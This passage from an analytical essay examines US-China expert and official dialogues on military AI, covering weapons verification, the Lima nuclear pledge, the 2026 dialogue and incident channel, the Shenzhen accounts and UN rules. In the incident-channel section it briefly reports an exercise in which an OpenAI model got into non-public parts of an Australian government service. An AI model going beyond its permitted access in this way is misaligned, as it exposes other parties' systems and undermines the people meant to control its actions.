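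Expert agreement is still useful because it suggests that official talks would not have to begin with an argument about whether AI fails. Experts' positions can also change. In 2021 the commission wrote that Chinese participants in track-two talks had been hesitant to say that China would let only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In January 2025, Kahl named human control of nuclear launches as a point on which the Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed, and the two presidents had endorsed it two months earlier. It is unclear whether the experts influenced the presidents.

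### Verification

Lu Chuanying, who studies cybersecurity, draws a different lesson from cyberspace than Allen does. He told the Brookings audience that experts had spent a lot of time on norms for responsible state behaviour, but that without the right technology it was hard to verify who followed them. States accused each other of breaking the norms. If Lu is right, starting earlier would not have made cyber governance work. He is more hopeful about AI because the discussion has turned to safety, which is more technical, and because nobody wants AI to get out of control.

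Weapons software is very hard to check. The commission saw no feasible technical way for states to show each other that a weapon is or is not autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states are unlikely to allow that because it would expose military secrets. Even a thorough inspection could be out of date the next day if the crew installed a new version. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the software, and check later whether it still matched. A match would prove that the program had not changed, but not how it would behave in battle.

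The commission wanted research into weapons that keep records of their own operation in a form that others can authenticate. Inspectors could then spot-check the records if they suspected a violation. This would work much better for some promises than for others:

| Promise | What the other side could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice of drone-swarm exercises | Whether a large exercise took place without notice | Simulations and small tests |
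| Have a person approve every shot | Authenticated records of each approval | Whether the person had time to think |
| Train no weapon on medical records | Data that the owner opens to inspectors | Copies kept elsewhere |
| Poison no training data | Whether the victim's data has changed | Who changed it |

A promise that nobody can check may still be useful if there is little to gain from breaking it. The commission argued this about a pledge that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A country that is confident its rivals are not automating their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. The commission calls this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but the situation it describes is closer to an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the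 other does.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a state scores 4 if both sides show restraint, 3 if it alone builds a risky system, 2 if both build one, and 0 if only its rival does. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good once *p* reaches two-thirds, and talks might make a state that confident. Now suppose that building alone scores 5, because the system would win battles. Building is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every *p*, so reassurance about the rival cannot make restraint the better choice.

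Unverified promises therefore make the most sense for systems that even their owners would fear, such as automated nuclear launch. For weapons that win battles, governments would need either verification or a less ambitious aim. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) prefer the less ambitious aim for the new official dialogue. They want the two countries to exchange technical best practices without negotiating an arms-control-style deal.

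### How people received the essay

Few people have responded to the essay directly. In December 2020, Zheng reported Fu and Allen's views in the South China Morning Post, and Gardels praised the project in Noema, whose owner had helped fund it. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) cites the essay in a footnote listing works that suggest subjects for track II talks. There seems to be no published criticism of the essay itself.

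The CNAS report and the commission's chapter appeared within a few months of the essay and discuss many of the same issues, but they are best treated as parallel work. The commission does not cite Fu and Allen, though it mentions in a note that Chinese experts had taken part in several track-two dialogues on military AI, and takes this as a possible sign that China wanted official talks.

### Doubts about unofficial talks

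Critics have said more about track-two talks in general. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) complain that most participants in the AI dialogues are foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. Sun works at CISS, so this criticism comes partly from inside. CISS lists a senior engineer from CETC, a defence company, among the project's members in 2020, so the Chinese team had some technical knowledge, but one engineer cannot tell the group what every laboratory is building.

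Involving more technical experts could also lead to more leaks. Guest and Williams worry that participants may reveal what their country's AI can do, either deliberately to build trust or by accident while discussing something else. A rival could then attack a weakness it had not known about. This complicates Meserole's argument, because the failures most useful to discuss are also useful to an enemy. For example, the United States could fairly safely share a memo on why image recognition fails in fog, but not one identifying which of its missiles has that problem. Guest and Williams suggest safer subjects, including testing practices and "red lines" that no developer should cross.

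The most basic objection to track two talks is that the participants have no authority. R. David Edelman accepts this in the 2026 Brookings podcast, and says track two can never claim more access than official talks. He says unofficial talks offer time and fresh ideas as well as deniability, because officials cannot fit in 100 hours of dialogue or 50-page studies of every detail, and outside experts may be more creative. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute went further at China-US Focus in June 2024, arguing that Chinese and American preferences on AI were so far apart that talks led by non-governmental organisations would bring greater security benefits than official meetings.

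Edelman's defence gives a convincing reason to hold the talks, which cost little compared with the weapons under discussion. It is much harder to show that the talks have changed policy. A government can use an idea from them without saying where it came from, or even deny the source, so there might be no public evidence of a success.

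## Official talks between the two governments since 2023

Fu and Allen wanted officials to take over the discussions that their experts had started. The two governments took almost three years to agree to hold official talks on AI. Since then they have publicly acknowledged only two rounds, in Geneva in May 2024 and in the United States in September 2026. Neither round seems to have been mainly about weapons.

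### Woodside and Geneva

On 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported a few days earlier that they would. They did agree to restore military contacts, which China had cut after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Those contacts would have been an obvious place to discuss Allen's questions about targets and oversight, but the presidents left AI to diplomats and White House staff.

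The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Ryan Hass later called the meeting "shambolic". Experts in the unofficial talks had found it fairly easy to agree on how AI systems fail, but that did not help much in Geneva, where each side arrived with a complaint about the other's policy. Officials may have orders to bring up export controls, which experts can leave to someone else.

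The two governments held no second round under Biden and did not return to the subject until Donald Trump had been back in office for more than a year. Participants in the unofficial dialogue kept meeting throughout.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made the most specific official commitment on military AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. The statement is not binding and does not cover the information leaders use to decide. If an AI warning system reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but would rely mostly on information from that system.

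The idea for this pledge emerged in later rounds of Fu and Allen's dialogue, and neither of them had proposed it in 2020. Colin Kahl suggested in January 2025 that the experts' agreement was linked to the presidents' statement. There is some reason to believe him, because Chinese participants still seemed hesitant about such a pledge in 2021. Something changed on the Chinese side while the two institutes were reporting to their governments.

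But the idea also had official sources. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on AI urged Washington to seek this commitment from China and Russia. The Biden administration committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France made the same promise that year. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when the review came out, so he may have brought the idea from the government into the dialogue as much as the other way round.

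The American government therefore probably did not get the idea from the unofficial talks. The talks may have helped persuade Chinese officials that the pledge was harmless, but only someone in Beijing could confirm that, and nobody there has done so publicly. China may also have agreed simply because the pledge meant giving up little.

### Why the Treasury took up AI

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, became the main American voice on AI talks with China. Bessent's interest began with concerns about banks. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them from sending money.

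During the Beijing visit, Bessent said the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state groups from getting powerful models, according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent: AI talks with China possible because of US lead* (2026). This overlaps only slightly with the 2020 essay. The experts also worried about non-state groups, but they were thinking about weapons, whereas Bessent was mostly concerned with software that could break into a bank.

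Bessent's reasons for talking also differ from Allen's. Allen thought both countries should talk because each was afraid of the other. Bessent said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as saying that Washington would write "U.S. values" into the best practices and "roll those out to the world". He may have said this for an American audience. If he meant it, China would have little reason to help write the rules, and the United States would have little reason to continue the talks if it lost its lead.

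Chinese commentary was more positive. Fudan University (2026) judged that the summit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure how much the new channels would achieve.

### The September agreement

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. They discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations. The ministry evidently did not count the Geneva talks, perhaps because it meant the first dialogue within the trade consultations.

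Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and says both sides adopted the term. China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The United States promised another exchange "by" November 2026, and China promised one "in" November.

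This is the closest the governments have come to the standing official talks that Fu and Allen wanted. But the stated subject is the "risks and benefits" of AI in general, and neither announcement mentions weapons. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry describing the dialogue just as broadly, as an "important pathway".

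In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of the American agenda. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, discuss keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and set up the incident channel. Only the point about human judgment comes near the essay's subject, and it could apply equally to civilian uses such as banking and to weapons. China's public summary does not list these topics, so they may be only what the Americans hope to discuss.

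The choice of officials makes it harder for the dialogue to cover weapons. Bessent and He are economic policymakers who could say little about how a warship's crew uses its missile defences, and neither government has named a defence official as a leader of the dialogue. Linking the dialogue to trade is also risky because the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI talks might stop too, even if both sides still find them useful. But trade negotiators meet often, and their talks have already given AI more official attention than it got in the two years after Geneva.

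It is also unclear how long Bessent will stay in charge of the dialogue. Trump said on 25 September that he would appoint a separate AI adviser, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026), but Bessent was still speaking for the dialogue two months later.

### Whether the November round took place

As of 17 November, the governments still had not announced a date for the next exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There seems to be no public report since then that they held or postponed it. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could call that the promised exchange. But an hour-long summit that also covered trade and Taiwan is a poor substitute for a working meeting. Officials may also have met without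 announcing it.

### The incident channel

There is no public evidence that the incident channel works yet. Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that, a week after the September announcement, Bessent said the United States "will propose" an incident warning system with China. In his November speech, he still spoke of "establishing" the channel. The two governments seem to have agreed that it should exist and left the details for later.

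Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. EconoTimes adds that the governments have not named the people who will answer. As a useful test case, it describes an internal exercise in June 2026 in which an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

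If an American model did the same to a Chinese health agency, Chinese security staff would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for espionage. A quick American message explaining that a test had gone wrong, and listing the time and addresses involved, would let them check the explanation against their own logs. But the company might not notice for weeks, or might not tell Washington. Beijing could also suspect that the message was a cover story, especially if the model had reached something valuable. For the channel to be useful, the governments would need to agree beforehand on when a company must report and what evidence it must supply.

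An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding. It resembles the crisis mechanism in CISS's summary of the October 2020 talks, but the experts' scenarios involved weapons that misfire, while Bessent describes a channel for incidents involving models. If an AI-enabled drone fired on a Chinese ship, it is unclear whether officials would use this channel or the older lines between the two armed forces.

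A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China refused. An AI channel could fail in the same way when both countries most needed it.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, had already published its own account, which Xiong (2026) reprinted for Guangming Online as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.

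| | Bessent | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Both presidents agreed | Xi called for closer coordination |
| Subject | Military decisions and operations | The security risks of AI in general |
| What humans must do | Be "involved" | Keep AI under "control" |
| Trump's part | He agreed with Xi | He asked for more cooperation on super intelligence |

The accounts don't contradict each other, since Xi could have agreed to Bessent's point in private and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish it. But the omission is noticeable, because Xinhua reports another agreement from the same meeting, to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Bessent also had a reason to play up AI, since officials had said beforehand that there would be no trade agreements to announce. Only the US reported a commitment on military AI after Shenzhen, whereas both governments had reported the commitment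 on nuclear weapons after Lima.

Xi's words are stronger than Bessent's in one respect, because controlling a system usually takes more than being involved with it. But a general call for AI to stay under human control is much easier to make than a promise about particular weapons.

Bessent did not describe the agreement consistently either. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover every shot, but the last covers only the start of an operation, so under it an officer could launch 200 attack drones and let them choose all their own targets.

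A person can do very little and still count as "involved". An officer could be involved by studying the evidence before approving each strike, but also by clicking through a list of targets at one a minute, or by having switched on an automatic mode an hour earlier. Allen's 2020 phrase, "appropriate human oversight or control", was also vague, but it implied that the person had some power over the weapon.

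The word "major" excludes the incidents that worried Fu and Allen most. A ship automatically shooting down one aircraft is not a major operation, but the other country might respond with one. It would be better to judge an action by what it could lead to. A single shot near Taiwan would then need more human attention than a large exercise in an empty ocean.

Even the meaning of "SI" is somewhat unclear. The White House uses it as another name for AI, but a defence ministry could later argue that a drone's simple targeting program is not super intelligence. The governments could settle this by publishing a definition. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

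### Cooperation alongside chip controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said in an interview that competition would not affect the military agreement. He also called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

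Bessent's position is coherent, because a government can restrict a rival's access to chips and still want to avoid an accidental war with it. But the controls can still damage the talks. China used the Geneva meeting to complain about American restrictions, and it could do so again. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the two sides may prefer to build trust on something easier first, such as farm trade. If he is right, military AI will probably remain a low priority for some time.

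### What experts want from the dialogue

Most expert proposals from 2026 are as modest as MacCarthy and Schonander's call for exchanges of best practice. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even this.

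In *Before the first AI crisis*, a blog post for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) stress that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. This is sensible, and the two-year gap after Geneva shows they were far from having one. Regular meetings would at least let officials learn whom to call.

These proposals would make the dialogue more likely to survive, but they mostly postpone the essay's harder questions. Methods for testing chatbots may help engineers test targeting systems, since both kinds of testing examine how a model behaves on unfamiliar data, but they won't help a captain decide when to turn off automatic fire. At some point the dialogue would need to include people from the armed forces, or the two militaries would need separate talks. Kahl's practical suggestions, such as giving notice of drone-swarm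 exercises, would suit either arrangement well.

### Rules made with other countries

Allen had asked what role the two countries should play in building international norms, and Meserole had hoped they would lead. So far, other countries have done more to promote such norms.

The United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. At the next conference, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The two governments supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly in 2024, but both resolutions dealt only with civilian uses.

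The two governments also disagree about who should write the rules for AI. China wants the UN at the centre, which fits Fu's call in 2020 for an inclusive international committee. Trump's administration rejects global rules. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A bilateral agreement avoids that objection, which may partly explain why Trump accepted a dialogue with Xi.

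Even so, after 13 years of UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

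China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It defines such weapons very narrowly, so its position is less ambitious than it sounds compared with the American one. The broader American definition covers weapons already in use, which gives the United States a reason to resist a binding treaty based on it. The drafters will have to agree on a definition between the two, and because the conference works by consensus, either country can block the result.
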